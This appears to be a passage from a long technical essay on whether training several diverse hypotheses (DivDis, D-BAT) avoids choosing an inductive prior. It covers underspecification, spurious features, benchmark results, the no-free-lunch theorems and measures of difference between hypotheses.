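# Does Training Diverse Hypotheses Avoid Choosing an Inductive Prior?

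## What is training several hypotheses meant to replace?

Diversification is an approach to machine learning for cases where more than one rule fits the training data. It trains several rules to fit the labelled examples and pushes them to give different answers on new inputs. A person then supplies a little more evidence, often a handful of labels, and keeps the rule that agrees with it best. Two influential methods are DivDis, from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), and D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), from *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022).

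Ordinary training produces a single rule, though others also fit the training data. In practice, the network's design and the training procedure together determine which rule it produces, and engineers mostly choose these for other reasons. Training several hypotheses is meant to replace this early, largely unexamined choice with a later one based on evidence.

### Hypotheses, priors and underspecified data

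A hypothesis is a rule that assigns a prediction to every possible input, including inputs that nobody has collected yet. A set of examples can test the rule only on the inputs it contains, so two hypotheses that fit the examples equally well can still make different predictions on other inputs.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Martin Arjovsky and three colleagues, provides the usual illustration. A network learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. It then fails on cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". Lee and colleagues use a stricter version, in which every cow has grass behind it and every camel has sand. Two hypotheses fit these photographs perfectly, one based on the animal and the other on the background, but they disagree about a cow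 in the desert.

If a few of the training cows stand on sand, the background rule gets those wrong and the animal rule doesn't, so the data favour the animal rule, if only slightly. If none do, more photographs of the same kind will not help distinguish the two rules. Training data are underspecified when several hypotheses fit them equally well but disagree on new inputs. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it once conditions change.

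A prior is a weighting of hypotheses that someone fixes before seeing the data. Bayes' rule shows why it matters so much in the cow and camel case. For two hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$ and data $D$,

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

When the two hypotheses fit equally well, the first fraction on the right equals 1, so someone who began with odds of three to one on the animal rule ends with the same odds.

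Neural networks rarely have an explicit prior, but they do have an inductive bias. This broader term covers anything that leads a learner to one hypothesis rather than another that fits the data equally well, including the architecture, the optimiser, the random initial weights and when training stops.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows how such a detail can act as a prior, using an example with no neural network. D'Amour and colleagues fitted a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.4 with D = 5 both give a growth rate of 0.2, but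 each early patient infects three others on average in the first case and two in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found parameter pairs that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Which pair the fitting procedure returned depended on the starting value of D, and the distribution from which they drew that value shaped the spread of forecasts.

### What ordinary training returns

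Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a network's weights to lower its average error on the labelled examples and produces a single hypothesis. When the data are underspecified, that hypothesis tends to rely on the simplest feature available.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to measure this. In one of them, every image is a handwritten digit from MNIST stacked on a small photograph from CIFAR-10, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Either half alone is almost enough to predict the label. After training, they scrambled one half at a time across the test images. All four architectures they tried lost the ability to tell the classes apart when the digits were scrambled, but scrambling the photographs had essentially no effect. The networks could have learned from the photographs,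 since one of the same architectures reached 95.4% when it had only the photographs to go on.

Synthetic data let Shah and colleagues define "simple" exactly. A feature is simpler if a classifier that uses it alone needs fewer straight pieces in its decision boundary to reach the best possible accuracy. Their networks relied on one simple feature even when 249 complex ones were also available. In another test, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and each complex feature was right every time, but the networks still used only the simple one. This preference for simple features can therefore lower accuracy even on the distribution the network trained on.

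Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out a limit of this kind of evidence in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. Earlier demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias used semi-synthetic datasets because there was no general and rigorous definition of a "feature", and features are easier to define in an image made of two separate parts. They offer a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. It is less certain how extreme the bias is in a large network trained on ordinary photographs.

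The easy remedy would be to train again from different random weights and hope the network learns a different rule. Shah and colleagues tried ensembles, which combine the predictions of independently trained networks, and on their datasets the ensembles still ignored every complex feature. D'Amour and colleagues reported results that seem at first to conflict with this. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies had a mean accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Copies of the language model BERT, trained to judge how similar two sentences are, also differed despite similar test scores. The correlation between a copy's gender associations for various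 jobs and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Both findings can be true. A new seed changes the trained model in ways the training procedure has no strong preference about, but has little effect where one feature is much simpler than the alternatives. For the cow and camel photographs, restarts would probably produce slightly different background detectors. D'Amour and colleagues call their reseeding a conservative probe that does not explore the possibilities exhaustively.

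### The near-optimal set

The hypotheses left standing after training form what D'Amour and colleagues describe as a set of near-optimal predictors. Lee and colleagues define it with a threshold. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the functions that a given kind of network can represent, and $L_S(f)$ the expected error of a function $f$ on the source distribution, the one that produced the labelled examples. Then

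$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L_S(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

for some small ε. The members of this set generalise well by the usual test, which is accuracy on fresh examples from the same source. That test therefore cannot choose among them. An engineer who holds back a tenth of the cow and camel photographs for validation will find the animal rule and the background rule tied.

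Such a set is usually infinite, so DivDis uses a second dataset, the target set, which contains unlabelled examples from the conditions in which the classifier will have to work. Two functions count as the same if they give the same answer on every target example. With two possible labels and 100 target images, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ distinct patterns of answers, a huge but finite number. Lee and colleagues call needing this extra data a mild assumption. They also remark that the target set can be seen as specifying which differences between functions matter most. The choice of target set therefore strongly affects what the method can find. For example, if the target set has no images of snow, DivDis treats two rules that differ only on cows in snow as the same rule.

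The method also assumes that the near-optimal set contains the wanted rule, which is not always true. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink marks doctors drew around lesions they judged cancerous. If a mark carries information that the rest of the image lacks, the most accurate rule on the source data has to use the ink, and a rule that ignores it may fall outside the set. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this failure from underspecification, and training several near-optimal rules does not fix it.

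### How DivDis and D-BAT work

DivDis uses one network with a shared body and several output layers, called heads, each of which represents a hypothesis. At each training step the procedure draws one batch of labelled source images and one batch of unlabelled target images, passes both through the network, and adds up three quantities:

$$\text{source loss of every head} + \lambda_1 \times \text{dependence between heads} + \lambda_2 \times \text{label imbalance}$$

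The source loss keeps every head accurate on the labelled examples. The second term is computed only on target images and penalises any pair of heads whose predictions carry information about each other, which pushes the heads towards statistical independence. The third term is optional and discourages a head from appearing different merely by labelling every target image a cow. It pulls each head's share of "cow" answers towards a figure set by the experimenter, such as the share in the source data. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count. The training step takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

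In a toy problem with points on a plane, the two heads at first learned nearly the same boundary and diverged only after about a hundred iterations, once both fit the source data. In the animal example, the unlabeled target set would contain some cows on sand and camels on grass. If both heads rely on the background, they make the same predictions on all of these images and incur the penalty. Switching one head to the animal lowers the total loss, because it reduces the penalty without increasing the loss on the source photographs.

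To select a head, the procedure ranks the target images by how much the heads' predictions differ. A person labels the few images at the top of the list, and the procedure keeps the head that gets the most of them right. The standard setting uses two heads and 16 labels, though a single label would be enough for the cow in the desert. Lee and colleagues also describe two alternatives. The first is to label target images at random, which wastes labels on images where the heads agree. The second needs no target labels. A person looks at heat maps showing which part of a source image each head relies on, and picks the head that relies on the right part. On the stacked digit and photograph images, these maps showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph.

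D-BAT trains separate networks one after another. The first is an ordinary network, which will most likely settle on the simplest feature. The second must fit the same labelled examples but is penalised for each unlabelled example on which it agrees with the first. D-BAT therefore rewards opposed answers, whereas DivDis rewards independent ones. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training the networks together, but advise against it because it tended to lose the simplest rule. They wanted to keep that rule because nobody knows beforehand whether the simplest feature is the spurious one. On their own version of the digit and photograph images, where the right answer depends on the photograph, ordinary training scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, and the better of the two D-BAT networks scored 73.3%.

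### The Waterbirds-CC result

The results that made the idea attractive come from Waterbirds, a benchmark of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The background matches the bird in 95% of the original training images. Lee and colleagues removed the mismatched training images, so that every bird appeared on its matching background, and named the result Waterbirds-CC, for complete correlation. They used the original validation images, without their labels, as the target set.

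They scored each method by worst-group accuracy. The test images fall into four groups by bird type and background, and the score is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. A rule that uses only the background gets every matched image right and every mismatched one wrong, so it scores zero, compared with 50% for random guessing.

| Method on Waterbirds-CC | Worst-group accuracy (2022) |
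|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Plain ensemble of two networks | 34.8% |
| Ensemble of two, then selection | 36.0% |
| DivDis with two heads | 82.4% |

The 7.0% is close to what a classifier using only the background would score. Two methods designed to handle spurious features, Just Train Twice and Group DRO, reached 26.5% and 47.1%, also below the 50% expected from random guessing. Both give more weight to training examples that break the pattern, but Waterbirds-CC has no such examples.

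The most informative comparison is between the last two rows of the table. Both methods produced two hypotheses and used the same selection step, but their scores differ by 46 points. Labels cannot pick out an animal rule that no member of the ensemble has learned. Labels alone also don't seem to explain the DivDis score, since Lee and colleagues report that DivDis with 4 target labels beat two other methods that trained directly on 128. The difference between 7.0% and 34.8% is less reliable, because the two figures come from separate comparisons and averaging two networks that both rely on the background should not raise the score by that much.

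Unlike the ensemble, though, DivDis also trained its heads on unlabeled target images. Pagliardini and colleagues describe the Waterbirds validation set as evenly mixed, with half the birds of each kind on the wrong background, so the images contained evidence that bird type and background can vary separately. The 46 points therefore reflect the combined effect of training the heads to disagree and using a target set well suited to that training.

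Results on other datasets were less uniform. Lee and colleagues made four similar tasks from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Each task used one attribute as the label and another as the spurious feature. DivDis had the best worst-group accuracy on three. On the fourth, which paired wavy hair with high cheekbones, it scored 67.1%, against 71.9% for ordinary training. They also tested DivDis on real chest X-rays, where some patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in place and a classifier can mistake the drain for the disease. They measured how well a model ranks collapsed-lung patients without a drain above healthy patients, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DivDis raised the score from 0.717 to 0.737. All of these results are from 2022 and compare DivDis with that year's baselines. The largest gain came from a dataset that the experimenters had altered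 so that the spurious feature correlated completely with the label.

### The argument for spreading belief

Lee and colleagues also argue from principle that, on the source data alone, "we have insufficient reason to prefer any member" of the near-optimal set over another. A learner's beliefs should therefore cover the set as fully as possible and give some weight to many functions with different inductive biases. They connect this with the maximum entropy principle, citing John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) and a 1957 article by the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads its weight, and the principle is to adopt the most even distribution that the available information allows. If the animal rule and the background rule are the only candidates and the available information favors neither, each gets a probability of one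 half.

The bird results seem to support the claim that a learner need not commit to one preference in advance, because it can keep the candidates open until it has a few labels to choose between them. But assigning one half to each rule is still a weighting, and it depends on having counted two rules rather than three. DivDis does not compute such a weighting. Lee and colleagues concede that principles of this kind are hard to apply to such a large set, and DivDis trains a few heads instead of the whole set.

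Which few hypotheses the method finds depends on five choices that someone has to make: how to score the difference between two hypotheses, which unlabelled examples to put in the target set, which network to use and what data to pretrain it on, how many hypotheses to train, and which target examples to label for the final selection.

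## Can any method generalise without a prior?

A learner generalises when it answers correctly for inputs that nobody has labelled. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the classic argument that examples alone are not enough for this in his 1980 report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of bias, also called inductive bias, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. Mitchell argued that a learner without such a basis can repeat its examples but cannot answer for any other input.

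### Eight kinds of photograph

Suppose photographs differ only in whether the animal has a hump, whether it stands on sand or grass, and whether it is day or night. That makes 2³ = 8 kinds of photograph, and we have labels for five. Humped animals on sand are camels, by day and by night. Humpless animals on grass are cows, by day and by night. The fifth kind, a humpless animal on sand by day, is also a cow, so the background alone doesn't determine the label.

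Three kinds have no label yet. Each could be labelled cow or camel, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete rules fit all five examples.

| Unlabelled photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hump, sand, night | cow | cow | cow | cow | camel | camel | camel | camel |
| Hump, grass, day | cow | cow | camel | camel | cow | cow | camel | camel |
| Hump, grass, night | cow | camel | cow | camel | cow | camel | cow | camel |

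Rule 4 is the animal rule. Rule 5 labels every photograph by its background except the one that refuted the background rule. Rule 5 fits the examples exactly as well as rule 4 does, although it looks contrived.

Every row has four cows and four camels, so a learner that keeps all eight rules and takes a vote gets a tie on every unlabelled photograph. A learner that answers only when all the rules agree can answer only for the five photographs that are already labelled. If someone then labels the humped animal on grass by day a camel, four rules remain, and they split two against two on each of the other unlabelled photographs. As long as every labelling is allowed, labelling one photograph doesn't help the learner label any other.

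Large neural networks are in much the same position, as Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data). If a network can express every possible labelling, low error on the source data constrains its answers only on that data. They conclude that diversification needs further biases, which in practice come from the network and how it was trained.

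DivDis can choose a rule for a whole dataset with 16 labels because it chooses between only two rules, one per head. Each head already links its answer on one photograph to its answers on all the others, so a label on a photograph where the heads disagree is evidence for or against each head's other predictions. Mitchell argues that labelled photographs don't supply those links, however many there are.

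### What abstaining assumes

A learner that gives no answer when the rules disagree seems to avoid assumptions altogether. It can generalise somewhat if it considers fewer rules.

Suppose the learner considers only rules in which a photograph shows a camel when every condition on some list holds, such as "hump" or "hump and sand". Only those two lists fit the five examples. "Sand" alone mislabels the cow on the beach, and any list that mentions day or night misses one of the two camels. Both remaining rules classify the humpless animal on sand at night as a cow, so the learner answers "cow". They give different answers for humped animals on grass, so the learner abstains on those.

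The learner could classify a photograph outside its examples only because it was restricted to lists of conditions. Riddle (1999), in lecture notes on concept learning, defines a learner's inductive bias as a minimal set of assertions from which, together with the examples, its answers follow. For candidate elimination, an algorithm that keeps every fitting rule in a given class, the only assertion she gives is that the true rule is in the class. If the true rule were rule 5 from the table, that assertion would be false. The rules the algorithm kept would all wrongly answer "cow", so there would be no disagreement among them to reveal the error.

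Similarly, if two trained heads agree about an image, their agreement justifies confidence only to the extent that they represent the other rules someone might reasonably hold.

### The pipeline as a single learner

A defender of diversification could accept all this and reply that the method doesn't rely on a preference, because labels determine which hypothesis is chosen. The usual answer is that training the hypotheses and choosing among them together form one learning algorithm, which still relies on a preference.

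Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines a scientist who uses cross-validation to choose from a fixed set of learning algorithms. The scientist trains each algorithm on part of the data, scores it on the rest, and then trains the winner on all the data. Because the set is fixed, this procedure is a rule that turns data into predictions, so the scientist is also a learning algorithm. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, similarly treat an engineer who picks a model after inspecting the data as forming "a single meta-learner" with that model.

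DivDis and D-BAT fit this description. Write $S$ for the labelled source data, $U$ for the unlabelled target set, $Q$ for the selection labels and $\theta$ for everything the designer fixes, including the network, its pretraining, the diversity measure and the number of hypotheses. The pipeline returns one rule:

$$f = A_\theta(S, U, Q)$$

The rule $f$ gives answers for images that nobody labelled. Other rules match every label in $S$ and $Q$ but give different answers for those images. So something besides the labels determined the choice of $f$, and that is a bias by Mitchell's definition. This holds however many hypotheses the pipeline trains, because it returns only one.

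Selecting a hypothesis with fresh labels still requires a prior. Zhu and Rohwer (1996), in *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, describe a widespread belief that cross-validation was an exception to the rule that no algorithm suits every prior, and they use numerical examples to argue that it is not. Gordon and desJardins use the same observation more constructively, treating a program that changes its own bias as carrying out a search "at the bias level", which researchers can analyse like any other search.

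The no-free-lunch theorems may not cover one version of DivDis, in which a person looks at heat maps and picks the head that relies on the animal, because nobody has written down the rule that the person follows. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, point out that the formal results cover only procedures that fully specify which conclusion follows from which data, and perhaps not everyday human judgement. But the person plainly has a preference, because they look at the maps in order to choose animals over backgrounds.

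### What the no-free-lunch theorem averages over

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned the informal argument into a theorem. Loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, the first has the lower expected error on as many possible true labellings as the second does. The theorem covers only errors on inputs outside the training set, measured with zero-one loss, in which an answer is either right or wrong.

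With two labels and no noise, Sterkenburg and Grünwald write the result as

$$\mathbb{E}_{f^* \sim \mathcal{U}}\left[L_{\bar{S}}(A(S))\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $A(S)$ is the rule that algorithm $A$ returns for the training examples $S$, $L_{\bar{S}}$ is the fraction of all other inputs that this rule gets wrong, and $\mathcal{U}$ gives every possible true labelling $f^*$ the same probability. We can check this result with the table of photographs. Whichever rule a learner returns, one of the eight labellings makes it right on all three unlabelled photographs, three give it one error, three give it two, and one gives it three. That is 12 errors over 8 labellings, an average of 1.5 out of 3.

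The theorem also covers methods for selecting among hypotheses. Wolpert's example is anti-cross-validation, which keeps the candidate with the highest error on the held-back data. It does as well as cross-validation on this average. Likewise, a version of DivDis that kept the head with the most mistakes on the selection labels would match the real one, on average, on the images without labels. The target set would not help either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that in Wolpert's original version the inputs may follow any distribution and the even weighting applies only to their labels, so knowing which photographs exist gives no information about their labels.

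In a working paper, Wolpert reports that some algorithms do have an a priori advantage when the loss is quadratic, meaning the squared distance between a stated probability and the truth. The table shows how this can happen. A learner that commits to "camel" or "cow" has a squared error of 0 or 1 on each photograph, which averages 1/2. A learner that keeps all eight rules and reports a probability of one half always has a squared error of 1/4. So there is a modest case for keeping hypotheses open, because it reduces the average error caused by false confidence, though it doesn't help the learner tell which photographs show camels.

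### Why a bias need not be a bad one

The even weighting is the theorem's weak point as a claim about real learners. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all labellings are equally likely, the next label is still fifty-fifty no matter how many examples a learner has seen. They trace the point to George Boole, who observed in 1854 that if each ball in a bag has an equal chance of being black or white, past draws have no bearing on future ones.

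If the network can express every labelling of the target images, no learner can learn anything when those labellings are all weighted equally. This is awkward for Lee and colleagues' argument that a learner should spread its beliefs over the near-optimal set. Wolpert called a world with this even weighting a "maximum-entropy universe" in an early paper that Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite. DivDis gets its results because it learns two rules that are easy to reach when training a particular network, rather than spreading belief evenly.

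Wolpert later said that he never recommended the even weighting as a belief and uses it as a tool for comparing algorithms. He adds that knowing the real world is uneven doesn't tell us which algorithm to use, since as many uneven weightings favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument treats all weightings as equal, again without a reason. They seem right to put the burden of proof on Wolpert. Whoever is right, a weaker claim holds without any averaging. For any procedure that maps data alone to conclusions, there is a situation where it does badly and another such procedure does well. The composite argument needs only this claim, which shows that every pipeline has a bias but leaves open that some biases may be far better than others.

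Sterkenburg and Grünwald then ask what a justification could look like. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, data and a model, where the model is a class of candidate rules that the user supplies. One can't fairly ask such an algorithm to work whatever the model. One can ask it to do nearly as well as the best rule in the model. Ordinary training on a finite class of $K$ rules, with $n$ labelled examples drawn at random, passes this test: its expected error exceeds that of the best rule by at most

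$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2n}}$$

For a choice between two heads with 16 randomly drawn labels, the bound is √(0.693/32), or about 0.15. A procedure that picks the worst performer has a matching guarantee of ending up near the worst rule. Choosing by labels is therefore clearly justified relative to a given pair of heads, but the bound also holds when both heads are useless.

This kind of justification is harder to give for the earlier stage, where the network produces the heads. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that method and model are difficult to separate in deep learning. A network can express such a broad class of rules that specifying the class does little to narrow down which rule training will find.

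Goldblum and colleagues ask which biases suit the real world. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Almost all random data are incompressible. Among strings of $n$ bits, at most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ have a program $k$ or more bits shorter than the string, which is one in 512 for $k = 10$. An even average over labellings therefore gives almost all its weight to labellings without any pattern, whereas the real datasets they examined compressed well.

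They also found that networks tend to produce simple outputs, sometimes even before training. Copies of the language model GPT-2 with random weights produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would. In another experiment, they turned each row of data tables on subjects such as airline delays into an image, with one pixel per entry, and trained a network designed for photographs on these images. It generalised well, although the images had no spatial structure for it to use. A bound based on the simplicity of the learned rules accounted for most of its performance. So one preference for simplicity can serve many unrelated problems, and the theorem gives no reason to think that every problem needs its own preference.

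This reply supports a preference for simplicity on ordinary datasets, where test cases resemble training cases. But Goldblum and colleagues explicitly set aside failures on test cases from a different distribution, which are the failures diversification is meant to prevent. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, a preference for simplicity led networks to rely on the digit rather than the photograph. A bias that works very well for most purposes can therefore still lead a model to rely on the background instead of the animal.

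Goldblum and colleagues favour soft preferences, where a learner considers a very wide class of rules but prefers some to others. Their simplest example fits a curve with a high-degree polynomial and penalises the higher powers more heavily. This polynomial did at least as well as a low-degree one when data were scarce, and matched a high-degree one without the penalty when data were plentiful.

The photographs show how a soft preference differs from a restriction. If rule 4, the animal rule, gets half of the total weight and the other seven rules share the rest equally, the humpless animal on sand at night is a cow with probability 1/2 + 3/14, or about 71%. If someone then labels it a camel, rule 4 drops out and the four rules that predicted "camel" remain. Both learners have a bias, but the one restricted to lists of conditions would have no rule left after that label.

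### Evidence and assumption

The composite argument groups the target set and the selection labels with the design choices, which can make them all look like assumptions. They are partly evidence, to differing degrees.

Selection labels are mostly evidence. The source data left the odds between the animal rule and the background rule unchanged, but a correctly labelled cow on sand shifts them. Suppose that each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Each label that matches the animal rule and contradicts the background rule then multiplies the odds in favour of the animal rule by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Someone who began at 99 to 1 against the animal rule would favour it by about 69 to 1 after three such labels. A few good labels can therefore outweigh a strong initial preference between two trained hypotheses. However, no number of labels can raise the weight of a hypothesis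 that no head represents, because that weight is effectively zero.

Unlabelled target images are a more mixed case, because their content is evidence but the designer chooses which ones to collect. A photograph of a bird on the wrong background shows that bird and background can vary separately, but not which of them the label follows. If a person's beliefs about which photographs turn up are independent of their beliefs about the correct labelling, seeing more unlabelled photographs shouldn't change their beliefs about the labelling. DivDis does change its hypotheses when the target set changes, so it relies on a link between the images and the correct labelling. It assumes, roughly, that the wanted rule's answers vary independently of the simplest rule's answers across the target images. That may often be true, but unlabelled images can't confirm it.

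The trained hypotheses are not a prior in the strict sense, because they depend on both the source data and the target set. The word "prior" fits better at the final step, when labels are used to select among the heads. Training finishes before anyone supplies those labels, so the heads are by then a fixed list of candidates that excludes every other hypothesis. The bias that was spread through the training procedure is now in a short list that a person can examine.

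### Removed, moved or weakened

People who say that diversification avoids choosing a prior could mean any of three things, and the arguments so far bear on them differently.

They could mean that the preference is gone and the data alone determine the final rule. The example of the eight photographs rules this out for any method that answers on unlabelled inputs. It doesn't rule it out for a method that never answers on them, but such a method is useless.

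They could mean that the preference has moved from the defaults of ordinary training to the target set, the diversity measure and the other design choices. The composite argument supports this reading in that there must be a preference somewhere in the pipeline, but it doesn't show where the preference is or how strong it is. Finding that out requires changing one part of the pipeline at a time and checking whether the final rule changes.

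Or they could mean that the preference has become weaker, so that the same evidence leads the pipeline to a good rule in more of the situations that might be real. In the cow and camel case, ordinary training succeeds if the label follows the background, while a pipeline that has trained both rules succeeds either way once it has a label or two. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that the pipeline must do worse elsewhere, but those losses may fall on labellings like rule 5, which hardly anyone would take seriously. Dismissing rule 5 is still a judgement about which rules are plausible, though a much milder one than assuming that the label follows the background.

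Only this last claim is a matter of degree, and experiments can test it if they give the methods the same evidence. The Waterbirds-CC comparison doesn't quite do this, because only DivDis trained on the target images. A cleaner test would give both methods the same target images and labels, and include tasks where the simplest rule is right as well as tasks where it is spurious.

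## What counts as a difference between two hypotheses?

A method that trains hypotheses to differ has to measure how much they differ. There is no neutral way to do so because, if every property counts equally, any two distinct objects share the same number of properties. A duckling then resembles a swan exactly as much as two swans resemble each other. The physicist Satosi Watanabe derived this result, called the ugly duckling theorem, in 1969.

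We can count the properties that two rules share using the eight rules from the table of photographs, which all fit the five labelled photographs and differ only on the three unlabelled ones. Here, a property is any group of rules. For example, "labels the humped animal on grass by day a camel" is the group containing rules 3, 4, 7 and 8. Eight rules form 2⁸ = 256 groups. A group that contains both rule 4 and rule 5 can include or leave out each of the other six rules, so these two rules share 2⁶ = 64 properties. The same calculation gives 64 for every other pair, including rules 3 and 4.

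Rule 4, the animal rule, differs from rule 3 on one photograph and from rule 5 on all three, so most people would say it is closer to rule 3. That judgement depends on a choice, though a sensible one, to use only three of the 256 properties, one for each photograph, and to ignore groups such as rules 1, 4 and 6 that nobody has a name for.

A measure that makes some pairs of hypotheses more alike than others must give some properties more weight. Weighting all properties equally is optional, as is accepting the even weighting behind the no-free-lunch theorem. Researchers have tried basing measures on a network's parameters, on how its output responds to each part of the input, and on its predictions.

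### Weights

Comparing weights is the most direct approach, since weights are the numbers that training adjusts. In 2017, Kuniaki Saito and two colleagues trained two classifiers on a shared feature extractor and penalized them when their weights pointed in similar directions.

For example, suppose the shared part of the network computes three numbers for each photograph. The first two both measure how sandy the background is, and the third measures the animal's hump. One head has weights (1, 0, 0) and another has (0, 1, 0). Their inner product is 0, which is what the penalty rewards, yet both heads detect sand and make the same prediction on every photograph. An animal detector with weights (0, 0, 1) would also have an inner product of 0 with the first head, so the measure can't distinguish a second background detector from an animal detector.

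Pagliardini and colleagues object to the 2017 method because two networks can compute the same function with different weights, and a shared extractor can learn features that let both classifiers use the same information without a penalty. They tested the method on images with a zero or a one above a seven or a nine, where either digit alone was enough to predict the label. At four penalty strengths from 0.1 to 100, it never produced a classifier that transferred to the target images.

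### Input gradients

Damien Teney and three colleagues proposed a measure in 2021 that looks at what each classifier responds to. An input gradient is a list with one number per pixel, each giving how much the classifier's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. For two classifiers $g_1$ and $g_2$ and an image $x$, the penalty is

$$\delta = \nabla_h g_1^*(x) \cdot \nabla_h g_2^*(x)$$

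Here $g^*$ is the classifier's score for the class it favours, and $h$ is either the image itself or a set of features that an earlier part of the network computes from it. Training pushes δ towards zero so that the two classifiers respond to different directions of change. The method calculates δ on the labelled source images, so unlike DivDis and D-BAT, it doesn't need photographs of cows on sand.

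The measure assumes that different rules respond to different parts of the input. This suits an image with a digit in one half and a photograph in the other, because a digit detector and a photograph detector respond to separate pixels. But two rules that both detect grass, one on the left and one on the right, also respond to separate pixels. When Pagliardini and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers this way on their images of two digits, no pair captured both digits well. When they required near-perfect accuracy on the source data, the classifiers' use of the harder digit improved only slightly. They suggest that gradients can be orthogonal in many ways while carrying identical information, and that the method may need more classifiers.

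Lee and colleagues ran a larger test with collages, a dataset from Teney's work. Each collage is a two-by-two grid containing an MNIST digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR photograph. In the source data, each block predicts the label perfectly. After training, they tested the hypotheses on collages in which the blocks varied independently. For each block, they recorded the best accuracy that any hypothesis achieved, where guessing would score 50%.

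| Method and collage size | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients, 16 × 16 pixels | 99.7% | 86.3% | 65.9% | 60.8% |
| Input gradients, 32 × 32 pixels | 99.8% | 49.6% | 52.0% | 49.7% |
| DivDis, 16 × 16 pixels | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| DivDis, 32 × 32 pixels | 96.5% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 52.7% |

The gradient method found something in all four blocks of the small collages but only the digit in the larger ones, even though the larger ones show more detail. Lee and colleagues think this is because a measure defined on the input is sensitive to the input's size. Going from 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 raises the number of pixels from 256 to 1,024. A gradient has one number per pixel, so the maximum number of mutually orthogonal gradients also quadruples, which gives the models more ways to satisfy the penalty while still using the digit.

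The gradient figures in the table come from Lee and colleagues' implementation of a rival method. With 16 models on small collages, their implementation matched or beat the published results on every block, so a simple coding error seems unlikely, though the method may have needed different settings for larger images. DivDis also trained on unlabelled collages whose blocks varied independently, which the gradient method doesn't use. Even so, DivDis did only slightly better than guessing on the photograph.

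More recent work on a different problem supports using gradients to measure difference. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, study classifiers that adjust themselves to new, unlabelled images as they arrive, usually by making their own predictions more confident. But five runs of one existing method, differing only in the random seed, reached almost the same confidence with accuracies ranging from 32.9% to 45.1%. Shamsi and colleagues instead adapt several copies of the classifier at once and average their predictions. They tried pushing the copies apart in their predictions, their weights and their input gradients, and separating the gradients stabilised adaptation most.

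Their copies all start from one trained network and can differ only in its normalisation layers, a small part of the network. A measure that makes the average of such copies more stable will not necessarily find a rule that ordinary training ignores. In one setting, averaging several copies without any diversity term gained 2.23 percentage points over the existing method. Teney and Ehsan Abbasnejad worked on both the 2021 method and the new paper. The new paper's result is compatible with the collage result because the best measure of difference depends partly on why people want different hypotheses.

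### Independent or opposed predictions

DivDis and D-BAT compare only the network's predictions on the target set, not what happens inside it. This avoids the problem of the two sand detectors, because two heads that make the same prediction on every target image count as the same, however they arrive at it.

DivDis measures the mutual information between two heads, which is how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of target images on which head $i$ predicts label $a$ and head $j$ predicts label $b$, and let $p_i(a)$ and $p_j(b)$ be the shares for each head separately. Then

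$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}$$

During training, the procedure estimates these shares from the heads' predicted probabilities on a batch of target images. The sum is zero when the predictions are statistically independent.

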